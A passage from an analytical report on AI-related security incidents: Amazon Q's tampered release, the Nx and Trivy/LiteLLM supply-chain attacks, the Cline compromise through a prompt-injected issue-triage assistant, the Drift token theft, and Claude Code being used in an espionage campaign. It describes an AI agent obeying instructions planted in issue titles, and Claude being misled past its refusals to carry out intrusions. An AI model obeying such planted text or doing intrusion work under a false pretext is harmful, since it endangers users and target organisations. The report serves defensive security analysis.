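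But Quinn was right that Amazon had been lucky. The OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, credits "safeguards" with preventing the damage. AWS's explanation contradicts this. The code got past the review of proposed changes, the tests and the release process, and was stopped by a mistake its author had made.

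Nobody knows how much damage the planted code would have done if it had worked. The OECD entry's figure of nearly a million exposed users is roughly the total number of installations, and AWS's notices don't give the number of people who received 1.84.0. The code also depended on a command-line version of the assistant, so users without that program would probably have been safe. Because the instruction never reached a model, the incident doesn't show whether the model would have followed it.

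The case is hard to classify because it was a real attack on real users, unlike EchoLeak, but caused no known loss. It could still count as realised harm by the standard Kumar and colleagues applied to one 2026 demonstration, since the planted code ran on users' machines without their consent.

### The intruder's stated motive

The intruder told 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's AI "security theater" and see whether the company would publicly admit to bad security. They described the code as "a wiper designed to be defective as a warning". In *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, 404 Media judged the actual risk of deletion to be low, but reported the intruder's claim that the same access could have done much more damage.

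Nobody has confirmed this account. The Stack thought the error was probably intentional, but anyone whose attack had failed could claim afterwards that they meant it to fail. The complaint posted on the morning of 13 July called Amazon Q useless and urged people to boycott it, which suggests that the intruder may simply have had a grudge. If the defect was deliberate, the intruder's restraint protected Amazon's customers, who could no more rely on that than on an attacker making a typing error.

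### Nx: a similar attack that took data

On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of Nx, and unlike the instruction planted in Amazon's assistant, this malicious code worked. Nx is a free toolkit for building software, installed about six million times a week. The attackers published their versions on npm, a registry from which developers download packages of code.

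In *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account of the attack, Juri Strumpflohner wrote that the malicious packages searched each computer for sensitive data, tried to use AI tools already installed there, such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded the results to public GitHub repositories. According to The Stack, the packages also tried to use Amazon's Q, which the July intruder's code had failed to reach.

Strumpflohner wrote that the packages were available for four hours. A copy of Nx's security advisory, Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c nx*, supports this for the main package, which first appeared at 6:32 pm and was gone by 10:44 pm US Eastern time. But two related packages stayed up until 6:20 the next morning, nearly 12 hours after the attack began.

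Nx confirmed the leak of users' data but did not publish a total. The best count comes from Wiz's analysis, summarised by SC Media, which found that the first wave exposed more than 2,000 secrets, such as passwords and keys, and 20,000 files. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* counted over 6,700 such repositories from at least 480 accounts, followed by more than 500 from a single organisation.

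Revoking the leaked GitHub tokens sooner might have prevented some of these later losses. Wiz found that almost 80% of them still worked on the evening of 29 August, three days after the attack. By the next evening, GitHub had revoked most of them, and only about 5% were still valid.

AI played a limited part in the theft. According to Wiz's figures in a news report republished by CISO2CISO, about half of the victims had a suitable AI tool installed, and AI extracted data in less than a quarter of cases. The malicious code could also steal credentials without AI.

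Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an attack that began when an employee at one victim organisation opened a code editor with an Nx plugin. The plugin updated itself and ran the malicious code, which stole the employee's GitHub token. Within 72 hours, attackers had full control of the organisation's AWS account. They copied files, shut down live servers and databases, and made the organisation's private code public. The Amazon Q instruction had also called for destroying cloud resources, but here the attackers did it themselves with stolen credentials.

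The attackers got so far because an automated system at the victim organisation had permission to create new administrators. Nx had a related weakness, since anyone who got into its repository could also publish to npm. Strumpflohner called this Nx's one critical mistake. Nx has since stopped using long-lived publishing tokens and now requires a person to approve each release. A similar check would have helped with Amazon's July release if the person approving it had looked at what had changed.

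### Later flaws in Amazon's tools

After the July incident, AWS added protection to CodeBuild against code that reads tokens from the service's memory. In August 2025, Wiz's researchers found that this protection had missed one process. They also found that faulty filters on four more AWS repositories let outsiders start builds reserved for approved people.

The researchers took over one of the four, which holds a software library used by AWS's management website, then stopped and reported the problem. According to Wiz's *CodeBreach*, published in January 2026, AWS fixed the filters within 48 hours. AWS (2026) said it had checked its other open-source repositories and found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaw.

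In June 2026 AWS disclosed two flaws in the Q Developer extensions. An attacker could exploit them by persuading a developer to open a malicious project folder, without breaking into Amazon. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) explains that one flaw let commands in the project's configuration files run automatically. The other involved a link in the folder to a file outside the area the user had agreed to trust.

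Wiz discovered the first of these flaws and showed that an attacker could use it to steal a developer's cloud credentials. Amazon Q can start helper programs that connect it to databases and other tools. It took the list of programs from a file in the project folder, and each program inherited the developer's credentials. The attack did not require the model to misinterpret any text, so it was not prompt injection, and a model better at recognising tricks would not have prevented it.

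Wiz and AWS disagree about how much the developer had to do for the attack to work. According to Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution*, Amazon Q did not ask for consent or check whether the user trusted the folder. AWS's notice says that the user had to trust the folder when prompted, and The Hacker News (2026) gave the same account. Even if AWS is right, developers might not have realised that trusting a folder would let it run programs with their credentials.

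Wiz reported the flaw on 20 April, AWS fixed it on 12 May, and neither company described any attacks that used it. The flaw scored 8.5 out of 10 for severity, while the tampered release of July 2025 scored 5.1 even though it had reached users. Wiz also listed similar flaws that researchers had found in other companies' coding tools (Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf).

Amazon Q now asks for permission before it starts programs listed in a project folder. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes earlier prompt-injection flaws that AWS had fixed the same way, by making the assistant ask before running certain commands. One of those fixes came out on 17 July 2025, the day Amazon released the tampered extension. That fix might not have helped against the planted code, which tried to start the assistant with approval requests turned off.

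## Cline's release system taken over through an AI assistant, February 2026

On 17 February 2026 somebody used a stolen credential to publish a version of Cline, an AI coding tool, that installed a second AI program on users' computers without asking. Unlike the token stolen from Amazon, the credential had probably leaked through an AI assistant that Cline used to sort problem reports from the public. Much of what went wrong afterwards came from ordinary mistakes. Nobody at Cline acted on a security report for 39 days, and staff deleted the wrong credential during the clean-up.

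### From a problem report to the publishing credentials

Cline is open source, and its developers work on the code in public on GitHub. Programmers use it as an extension to their code editor or as a separate program, the Cline CLI, which runs in a text window. Anyone with a GitHub account can report a problem by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025 Cline added an assistant, built on Anthropic's Claude, that read each new issue and responded to it.

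The title of each issue went straight into the model's instructions, so a stranger could use a title for prompt injection. The model could also run commands on the temporary machine where it worked. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes the arrangement as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning that any user could run commands on that machine. This goes against David C's rule of thumb, since the model had far more privileges than the strangers whose text it read.

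The assistant could read Cline's code but not change it, and it did not have the publishing credentials. However, GitHub temporarily stores files that automated jobs can reuse to save time, and the assistant shared this storage with a job that had the credentials and published a test version of Cline every night. Somebody who controlled the assistant could replace the stored files with tampered ones, and the nightly job would later load them and run the intruder's code.

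The credentials also gave more access than publishing a test version required. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who reported the flaw, explained in *Clinejection* (2026) that the marketplaces for editor extensions tie tokens to a publisher, not to a single extension. On npm, the registry that had also carried the malicious versions of Nx, Cline used one package for both test and official versions. A token from the nightly job could therefore publish an official release. Cline told Khan that its official release process required a maintainer's approval, but anyone holding the token could bypass it.

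Khan tried the attack on a copy of Cline's repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed his planted instruction in every attempt. But when Wang and colleagues rebuilt twelve prompt-injection attacks on real products, five newer models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. This somewhat overstates the models' resistance, because the planted text reached them in only 108 of the 166 sessions with a usable log.

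Khan's instruction was also hard for Claude to judge, because it told Claude to install a software package and the harmful code was inside the package, which Claude had no chance to inspect before the code ran. A newer model might well have refused, but Cline would still have been relying on the model to refuse every time a stranger opened an issue.

### Khan's unanswered report

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email to Cline's security contact. Another researcher then raised it with Cline's team on the chat service Discord. Khan emailed one of the developers on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on X on 18 January and emailed the company again on 7 February. He received only a ticket number in reply.

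Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the assistant within 30 minutes. Cline could presumably have removed it on 1 January if someone had read his report that day. The company later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

Publishing details of the unfixed flaw risked helping attackers, but it probably did little damage, because the way in was closed half an hour later and the theft had apparently already happened. Khan had been watching Cline's public build records since his report, and he noticed suspicious failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February. They resembled the traces left by a tool he had written to demonstrate this kind of tampering. The tool is public, so the intruder may have used it.

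Michael Bargury, who also looked into the Amazon break-in, searched an archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January that was probably the attack. Its title contained a planted instruction (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury, 2026). Cline had received Khan's report almost four weeks before that date, and Khan published twelve days after it.

Cline removed the assistant on the day Khan disclosed the flaw, so the intruder must have stolen the credential before the removal and only used it on 17 February. *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an analysis by the security company Snyk, instead describes an intruder who exploited the flaw eight days after the disclosure.

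### The token that still worked

After removing the assistant, Cline began replacing its publishing credentials. It says it replaced both tokens for the editor extension. For npm, however, staff deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one.

On 10 February, someone wrote anonymously to Khan, claiming to have working credentials for Cline's accounts on npm and OpenVSX, an extension marketplace. Khan forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials, that the old ones were no longer valid and that users didn't need to do anything. After the unauthorised release, Cline wrote to Khan that he had been right and that it should have investigated more carefully.

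Cline may not have needed the token, because it had already started publishing with short-lived credentials that npm issues to one particular automated build. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026), an analysis for the security company Endor Labs, found that Cline had apparently not switched off the older, token-based method, although npm recommends doing so.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, the intruder used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of the Cline CLI. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that a monitoring system run by another security company, StepSecurity, flagged the release 14 minutes later. Earlier releases had come from an automated build and carried proof of their origin, but the intruder published this one by hand, without that proof.

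Cline released a clean version at 11:23 and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after 2.3.0 appeared. Deprecation warns users away from a version but does not delete it, and the file was still on npm when Plate wrote his analysis. Early detection helped mainly people who delay installing new software. StepSecurity sells a check that blocks any version less than two days old, which would have blocked 2.3.0.

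Likhith put the number of downloads at about 4,000. Others soon reported this as the number of compromised machines, as in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a news item that took its headline from another company's blog. The two numbers can differ because automated build systems can download a package many times. Plate reported 418,545 downloads for the previous 30 days, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours, so 4,000 is close to the package's normal traffic.

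Some people did install OpenClaw. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft noticed a "small but noticeable uptick" in installations that day, but it did not give a number.

### Was the release harmless?

The Cline program in version 2.3.0 was identical to the one in the previous official release, but the intruder had added a single instruction that made npm install OpenClaw as well. npm packages can contain scripts that run during installation, and *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) points out that such attacks are hard to notice because the user is only installing software in the normal way.

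OpenClaw is a free AI agent by Peter Steinberger that runs on the user's own computer. It can run commands, work with files and browse the web, and many people install it on purpose. By early 2026, more than 160,000 GitHub users had marked it as a favourite.

Cline called OpenClaw a legitimate project that "does not pose a security risk" and said no user on any platform had received malicious code. Plate largely agreed. He considered the impact low and thought the attack had "more the character of a prank".

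Likhith considered OpenClaw particularly dangerous to install on somebody's computer. It can read passwords and keys that the user can read, and its background service keeps running after a restart, even if the user removes Cline. On a company's build server, it could expose the keys to the company's cloud accounts. Yuval Zacharia, a researcher quoted by Snyk, saw it as a ready-made tool for an intruder, who could control it by sending it plain-text messages.

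The main factual disagreement is about the background service. Likhith wrote that OpenClaw installs it, while Plate found that this release neither installed nor started it. Plate is probably right about this release, because Likhith seems to have been describing OpenClaw after somebody has set it up. If the service never started, an intruder could not have sent messages to it.

Likhith also cited a severe flaw that let attackers take control of OpenClaw. But the flaw affected only versions before 2026.1.29. Cline's tampered release fetched the newest version of OpenClaw available in mid-February, which should have included the fix.

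Still, Cline's statement was too strong. OpenClaw was safe on these computers only as long as nobody started it, and their owners did not know it was there. On 28 February, eleven days after the release, OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports, described another severe flaw that let malicious websites hijack a user's OpenClaw agent. Anyone who had not removed the unwanted copy and later tried it could have been exposed.

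Plate also said users did not need to replace their passwords and keys, whereas Snyk told them to replace any that the affected machine could reach. Snyk has a security partnership with Cline, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger.

Cline's security advisory on GitHub rates the incident as low severity, but Bargury objected that "this is as high as it gets". Both ratings make sense, because what reached users did little or no known damage, but the intruder could have put anything in the release. OSV's *MAL 2026 1380* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists the release as malicious code but also quotes Cline's advisory, which calls OpenClaw non-malicious.

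A similar but more harmful attack happened in September 2026. Somebody compromised two packages belonging to MemOS, a system that gives AI agents a memory. One was a plugin for OpenClaw. Zanki (2026), in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, reported that the packages installed programs that stole developers' credentials.

Cline's claim that nobody lost data is reasonably well supported. Anyone could compare the tampered package with the original, and Bargury also found that only the installation instruction had changed. Cline then checked everything it had published on npm and three extension marketplaces between 21 December and 17 February and found no other unauthorised version.

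But the users had not agreed to install OpenClaw, so the release could still count as realised harm by Kumar and colleagues' standard, even though nobody has reported a loss.

### The unknown culprit

Nobody has publicly identified the intruder. The best lead is the GitHub account that opened the issue on 28 January. That account no longer exists, and its name closely imitated that of a GitHub service. Khan told Bargury which accounts were his, and this was not one of them. He has also said he tested the flaw only on a copy of Cline's repository.

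However, that copy may have given the intruder the idea. It was public, and from 2 January anyone who followed Khan's activity on GitHub could find it and read the instructions he had planted there, while his private report went unanswered. Bargury concluded from the similar wording in the January attack that the intruder had copied Khan's instructions. Other researchers had also publicly described this type of weakness before Khan's disclosure, so a determined intruder could have found it independently.

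Bargury, who investigated with the help of an AI tool, thinks the account belonged to a bug hunter, someone who looks for security flaws in the hope of a reward. Just before the attack on Cline, its user had tried a different technique on a test repository of the software company New Relic, which Bargury says had invited bug hunters to look for weaknesses. He considers the release of 17 February a demonstration.

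The choice of OpenClaw fits this theory, and so does the anonymous email, if the intruder sent it. The intruder may also have held the tokens for Cline's editor extension for more than a week before Cline replaced them. Cline had recently celebrated five million installations, and many users' editors install updates automatically, so the extension offered a much better opportunity to do damage than the CLI did. But the intruder may never have got those tokens, or may have tried them too late.

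The weakest part of the theory is the link between the January and February events. The archive shows who planted the instruction but not who used the npm token three weeks later, and a stolen token can be passed to someone else. A bug hunter would also normally report a working credential to the company without using it to install software on strangers' computers. *Incident 1680* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, attributes the release only to an "unknown actor".

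### AI failures and ordinary ones

The release required several failures, and Cline announced a remedy for each:

| What went wrong | What Cline did about it |
|---|---|
| An assistant that read strangers' text could run commands | Removed the assistant. Any future automation will be read-only and unable to run commands |
| The nightly job loaded files from storage that the assistant could tamper with | Stopped using this storage in every job that handles publishing credentials |
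| A long-lived token could publish official releases | Switched npm publishing entirely to short-lived credentials tied to a specific build |
| Staff deleted the wrong token and trusted a management page | Now requires staff to test that the credential itself no longer works |
| Nobody acted on Khan's report | Began setting up a formal process for security reports, with deadlines and a monitored inbox |

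Only the first of these failures is specific to AI. A conventional program that sorted issues by keyword would not have followed instructions written in one. Khan pointed out that the assistant could have done its job without running commands, and recommended that Cline limit it to reading files and a few necessary actions on GitHub. A planted instruction might still have produced a bad reply to an issue, but it could not have reached the nightly job this way.

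The other four failures could happen at a company that uses no AI. Snyk compares the case with a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a maker of computer-vision software, in which intruders exploited a badly configured build system to publish malicious packages. An intruder could get in at Cline with a sentence in English rather than the code needed at Ultralytics.

Cline could also have stopped the attack by correcting its ordinary failures. If it had acted on Khan's report before 28 January, it would have closed the route before the planted issue arrived. Even after the theft, it could have prevented the release by deleting the right token or by turning off token-based publishing, which required no knowledge of prompt injection.

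When Cline published its account, it was still working on its process for security reports. It had asked outside security firms to help audit its build and release systems, and was reviewing how it used and approved credentials for automated jobs.

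## Security companies and a security scanner breached through connected software, 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 intruders used access tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chatbot, to copy customer records from other companies, including several computer security companies. In March 2026 somebody used stolen credentials to tamper with Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. Five days later, somebody tampered with LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models. The intruders used genuine credentials each time, as in the attack on Cline, whose staff had missed one working token. The known harm was much greater than in the Cline attack.

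### How a chatbot comes to hold a key to customer records

Drift, which Salesloft bought in 2024, is software that chats with visitors to a company's website. Businesses typically connect it to their other systems to track their dealings with customers, according to The Record. They commonly connected it to Salesforce, a service for storing records of customers, sales and support requests.

To set up such a connection, an administrator logs in to Salesforce and approves the chatbot's request for access. Salesforce then issues tokens to the chatbot's maker. An access token works like a temporary pass, and a refresh token lets its holder get a new access token when the old one expires. Under this system, called OAuth, the administrator doesn't have to give the chatbot's maker a password.

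But the chatbot also has to work at night, when nobody is there to log in, so its tokens must work without a person. Anyone who copies them can usually do whatever the chatbot could, without the password or phone code an employee would need. The chatbot's maker holds tokens for all its customers, so one break-in there can expose many companies.

### From Salesloft's GitHub account to hundreds of companies

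*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of the thefts. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruder used Drift's tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The intruder then searched the data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and other credentials, which Google thought were the main target. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce.

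Salesloft initially indicated, wrongly, that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google said the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

CRN's *Cloudflare Says Customer Support Data Impacted In Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025) lists Google and the security firms Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks among the affected companies. However, Google says it was never a Drift customer and that nobody broke into its own systems. The affected email accounts belonged to Workspace users who had connected them to Drift.

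The number of victims is uncertain. In August, Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, a figure that does not appear in Google's own notice. In September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed they were affected. The true number is probably well above 22, because that figure includes only companies that came forward. Cloudflare, one of the victims, also wrote of hundreds of affected organisations, but may have been relying on Google's information.

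Salesloft explained the cause in September, after an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response company. An intruder had used Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 to download code, add a guest user and set up automated jobs. The intruder then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens, according to Salesloft's statement in CyberScoop. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

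SecurityWeek (2025) reported that the company also said the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift. That may be true of the chatbot's code, but the way Salesloft ran the product was part of the cause, because Drift's cloud environment held working tokens that an intruder could copy and use from other computers.

The intruder used the chatbot's tokens to query Salesforce directly, so they didn't need to talk to the chatbot. The failure was in the product's standing access to customer data, not in the language model. The breach involved no planted instructions or wrong answers, and a calendar program with the same access would have exposed the same records.

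### What Cloudflare lost

Cloudflare, which sells services that speed up and protect websites, used Drift to let visitors to its own site contact the company. Cloudflare's (2025) report on the breach, published on 2 September, gives an almost minute-by-minute account of the intruder's actions.

The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account late on 12 August. Over the next two days they worked out what kinds of records it held, how many there were and how much data they could request before reaching Salesforce's limits. About two days later, they returned to count the support cases. On 17 August they switched to a different server and copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs.

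Cloudflare began responding on 23 August, six days after the theft, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it about the unusual activity. The tokens had been revoked on 20 August, which was also too late to protect Cloudflare's data.

The stolen data consisted of customers' contact details and the subject lines and text of their support cases, without attachments. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to send passwords or keys, but some paste them into support requests. The theft could therefore put Cloudflare's customers at risk too, even those who didn't use Drift.

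Cloudflare wrote its own tools to search the stolen text and found 104 tokens that gave access to its services. It replaced all of them and found no suspicious activity linked to them. It could not replace passwords to other companies' systems, so it urged customers to replace any credentials they had ever shared through a support case.

Cloudflare also removed all of Salesloft's software and disconnected every other outside product from Salesforce. It reconnected these products with new credentials, which it now replaces every week.

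### How intruders got back into Trivy

Trivy is a free scanner that looks for known security flaws in software. Aqua Security develops it and also sells a commercial version. Many developers run Trivy automatically whenever they build their software, often on a machine that holds the credentials for publishing that software, so a tampered copy of Trivy can steal those credentials.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when somebody exploited a badly configured automated job on GitHub and stole a powerful access token. At least 33 automated jobs across Aqua's projects used the token, according to BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later*.

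Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. According to Trivy's security advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the replacement took a few days, and an intruder who still had one working credential could have used it to copy the new ones. BoostSecurity had suspected that Aqua never replaced the stolen token, but the advisory is better informed.

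On 19 March the intruder published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also changed two add-ons, trivy-action and setup-trivy, which developers use to run the scanner in automated builds on GitHub. Developers select a version of an add-on by its label, such as 0.34.0, and anyone who controls the project can normally move a label to different code. The intruder moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 labels.

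Projects that had changed nothing therefore ran malicious code the next time they built their software. The code collected credentials and then ran the real scan, so the results looked normal.

Aqua's timeline says that the Trivy team had identified and contained the attack by about 20:38 UTC, three hours after it began. But the advisory shows that some of the malicious software remained available for much longer, and that more followed on 22 March:

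| Tampered software | First available (UTC) | Available for about |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | 3 hours |
| setup-trivy | 19 March, 17:43 | 4 hours |
| trivy-action | 19 March, 17:43 | 12 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22 March, 15:43 | 10 hours |

The intruder used separately stolen credentials to publish the two later versions on Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-to-run software. On the same day, they made some of Aqua's internal code public. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned that people who had downloaded the malicious versions, including anyone who had asked for the latest version, might have lost cloud credentials and other secrets.

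Aqua could not warn every user directly, because it keeps no full list of who uses the free scanner. The Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) reported that a few of the foundation's software projects used trivy-action.

itaysk (2026), in *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, later apologised for the Trivy team, which had "failed to adequately protect its supply chain". The team reset all its credentials and tightened control over who could publish.

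### Did an AI attacker take part?

Some outside researchers blamed the February theft on an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw. StepSecurity (2026) wrote that the bot stole the token on 28 February, and that the intruder then used it to make Trivy's code repository private, delete many past releases and publish a suspicious file under Trivy's name.

GitHub's logs contradict the claim that the bot stole the token that day. Trivy's lead maintainer compiled a timeline from them, which the blogger Stéphane Robert reproduced. It shows that someone began misusing the token at 12:01 UTC on 27 February, about 15 hours before hackerbot-claw submitted its proposed change to Trivy. The theft seems more likely to have happened just after midnight on the 27th, when another account, since deleted by GitHub, submitted a change that set off Trivy's automated jobs.

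The bot may still have been involved. The intruder had stolen the token for Aqua's automated account. BoostSecurity found that this account created branches (separate lines of work on the code) named with the same two emoji the bot used in its proposals. Whoever ran the bot therefore probably had the token by 28 February. They may also have controlled the deleted account, but the logs don't show this.

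Neither Aqua's notice nor LiteLLM's accounts of its own incident mention an AI attacker. The evidence supports at most a limited role for an automated bot in February. It does not show that AI broke into Trivy or carried out the March attacks.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is free software that gives developers access to hundreds of AI models through a single interface. On 24 March 2026 somebody uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, a registry of software packages for the Python programming language. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company believes the attack started with Trivy, a security scanner it used on its own software.

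The company's chief executive and chief technology officer gave a fuller explanation in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). LiteLLM's build system did not specify which version of Trivy to run, so it could pick up a malicious one. Every build step shared an environment that contained long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Dholakia and Jaff believe the malicious scanner read these credentials and the intruder used them to upload packages to PyPI without going through LiteLLM's release process.

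This explanation fits the dates but has not been confirmed. Mandiant was still working to confirm the source when Dholakia and Jaff wrote. Aqua's notice does not mention LiteLLM, but it reports that attackers were using stolen credentials to spread malicious software through npm, the registry also involved in the Nx and Cline attacks.

The malicious LiteLLM versions searched computers for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials. NHS Digital (2026) warned that the code could run whenever somebody used Python in the affected environment, even if they never used LiteLLM. Some people may not have known they had LiteLLM, because other packages, including toolkits for building AI agents, install it automatically.

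LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, but NHS Digital puts the block almost three hours after the upload. LiteLLM warns anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that they may be affected, which covers the longer period. The company does not say how many people installed the malicious versions.

The intruder exploited how the company built and published LiteLLM, an AI product. As with Drift, the attack did not depend on a language model failing.

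### The arrests in Australia

Part of the malicious code in Trivy carried the name "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". TeamPCP is a group known for attacking badly configured cloud systems. Aqua said somebody could have added the name to mislead investigators, but thought TeamPCP's involvement plausible because the code resembled the group's earlier tools.

On 26 August 2026 Australian police, working with the FBI, arrested two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*. The men face 14 charges between them over their alleged roles in TeamPCP, according to Vicens's *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking*. The charges against the younger man include unauthorised modification of data and dealing with the proceeds of crime. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) had learned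 his identity in June and had been in contact with him since.

Police estimate that the campaign may have compromised more than 1,000 organisations and enabled the theft of over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. Repairing the damage could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*. In the Australian Federal Police's press conference transcript, *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), an officer said that the malicious code had caused financial losses and interrupted organisations' work. Vicens reports that criminals later extorted some of the businesses.

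These estimates cover TeamPCP's whole alleged campaign, so they aren't a count of Trivy's or LiteLLM's victims. The charges are only allegations, and Information Age wrote only that the affected tools "may have included" these two products.

### Why other defences did not stop the intruders

In both cases, the intruder used a trusted supplier's credentials to get past defences that were otherwise working. Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had entered its network. Salesforce gave the intruder the data because the tokens were genuine. Developers who ran the malicious version of Trivy got it from official sources, and if LiteLLM's explanation is right, PyPI accepted the tampered packages because the uploader had valid credentials.

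Some precautions limited the damage without anyone having to recognise the intruder. Aqua builds its commercial products on separate systems and reviews changes from the free version before adding them. It found no sign that the malicious release had reached those products. LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe because the company had specified the exact version of each component. It had not done the same for the scanner in its build system.

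The intruder left only one trivy-action label alone, 0.35.0, which belonged to a release that GitHub's tamper protection had locked. Aqua had turned this feature on about two weeks before the attack. Aqua's notice includes a second explanation, that the label already pointed to the code the intruder was using as a starting point, so moving it would have been awkward and might have attracted attention.

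Because the intruder could move trivy-action's version labels, developers needed to specify the exact code by its digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the code. Even this did not protect everyone, because some older versions of trivy-action fetched another add-on, setup-trivy, by its label. A developer could specify safe code for trivy-action and still receive a malicious copy of setup-trivy.

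LiteLLM has since started specifying exact versions throughout its build system. It also plans to run security scans separately from publishing, use short-lived credentials and wait before adopting new versions of other people's packages. Waiting would have helped here and with Cline's tampered release, though it also delays security fixes.

Drift's customers had no comparable way to prevent the theft, because Salesloft held the tokens, but they could limit what a thief could do with one. Cloudflare recommends giving each outside product only the access it needs, never using administrator accounts for suppliers, and accepting connections only from expected internet addresses. Cloudflare does not explain why a chatbot for website visitors could read old support cases. If the chatbot had only been able to add new enquiries, the intruder could not have used the stolen token to copy those cases.

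## Claude used in an espionage campaign, September 2025

In September 2025, a group of hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into companies and government agencies. In the Drift and LiteLLM incidents, by contrast, intruders attacked the AI products themselves.

Anthropic calls the group behind the campaign GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) and from interviews with the company's staff. Anthropic did not name the targets.

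The report says the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) said there were no more than four, some of which yielded sensitive information. The US government was not among the victims, but Anthropic wouldn't say whether the government had been a target.

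Some news reports wrongly described all the targeted organisations as victims. Text above Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic’s AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* said that Claude Code had infiltrated 30 organisations, but the article itself said that only a few attempts succeeded. The opening sentence of CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* made the same mistake.

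### How people and Claude divided the work

The hackers chose each target and entered it into software they had built around Claude Code. Claude then surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, tested them, collected credentials and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. It did much of this with existing security tools the hackers had connected to it. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the hackers presented it as legitimate security testing.

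People approved the most consequential steps. They decided when to move from surveying a target to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take. In a shorter account published with the report, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in the campaign against each target. On the scale used by Kumar and colleagues, this arrangement falls between an approval-gated copilot and a semi-autonomous agent.

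The report gives two examples of how long Claude and a person each worked. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes.

### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the "tactical work", meaning the hands-on steps of the break-ins. It based this estimate on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity. The report doesn't say whether the percentage refers to hours, commands or completed tasks, which could give different figures. Measured by time, Claude's share in the two examples would be between 86% and 99%.

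The shorter account says that AI performed 80% to 90% of "the campaign", which is a broader claim than the estimate supports. The estimate leaves out the work of building the software that directed Claude. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that people did this work and that it was the hardest part of the system. The figure also doesn't measure how much of Claude's work was useful, since failed attempts also take effort.

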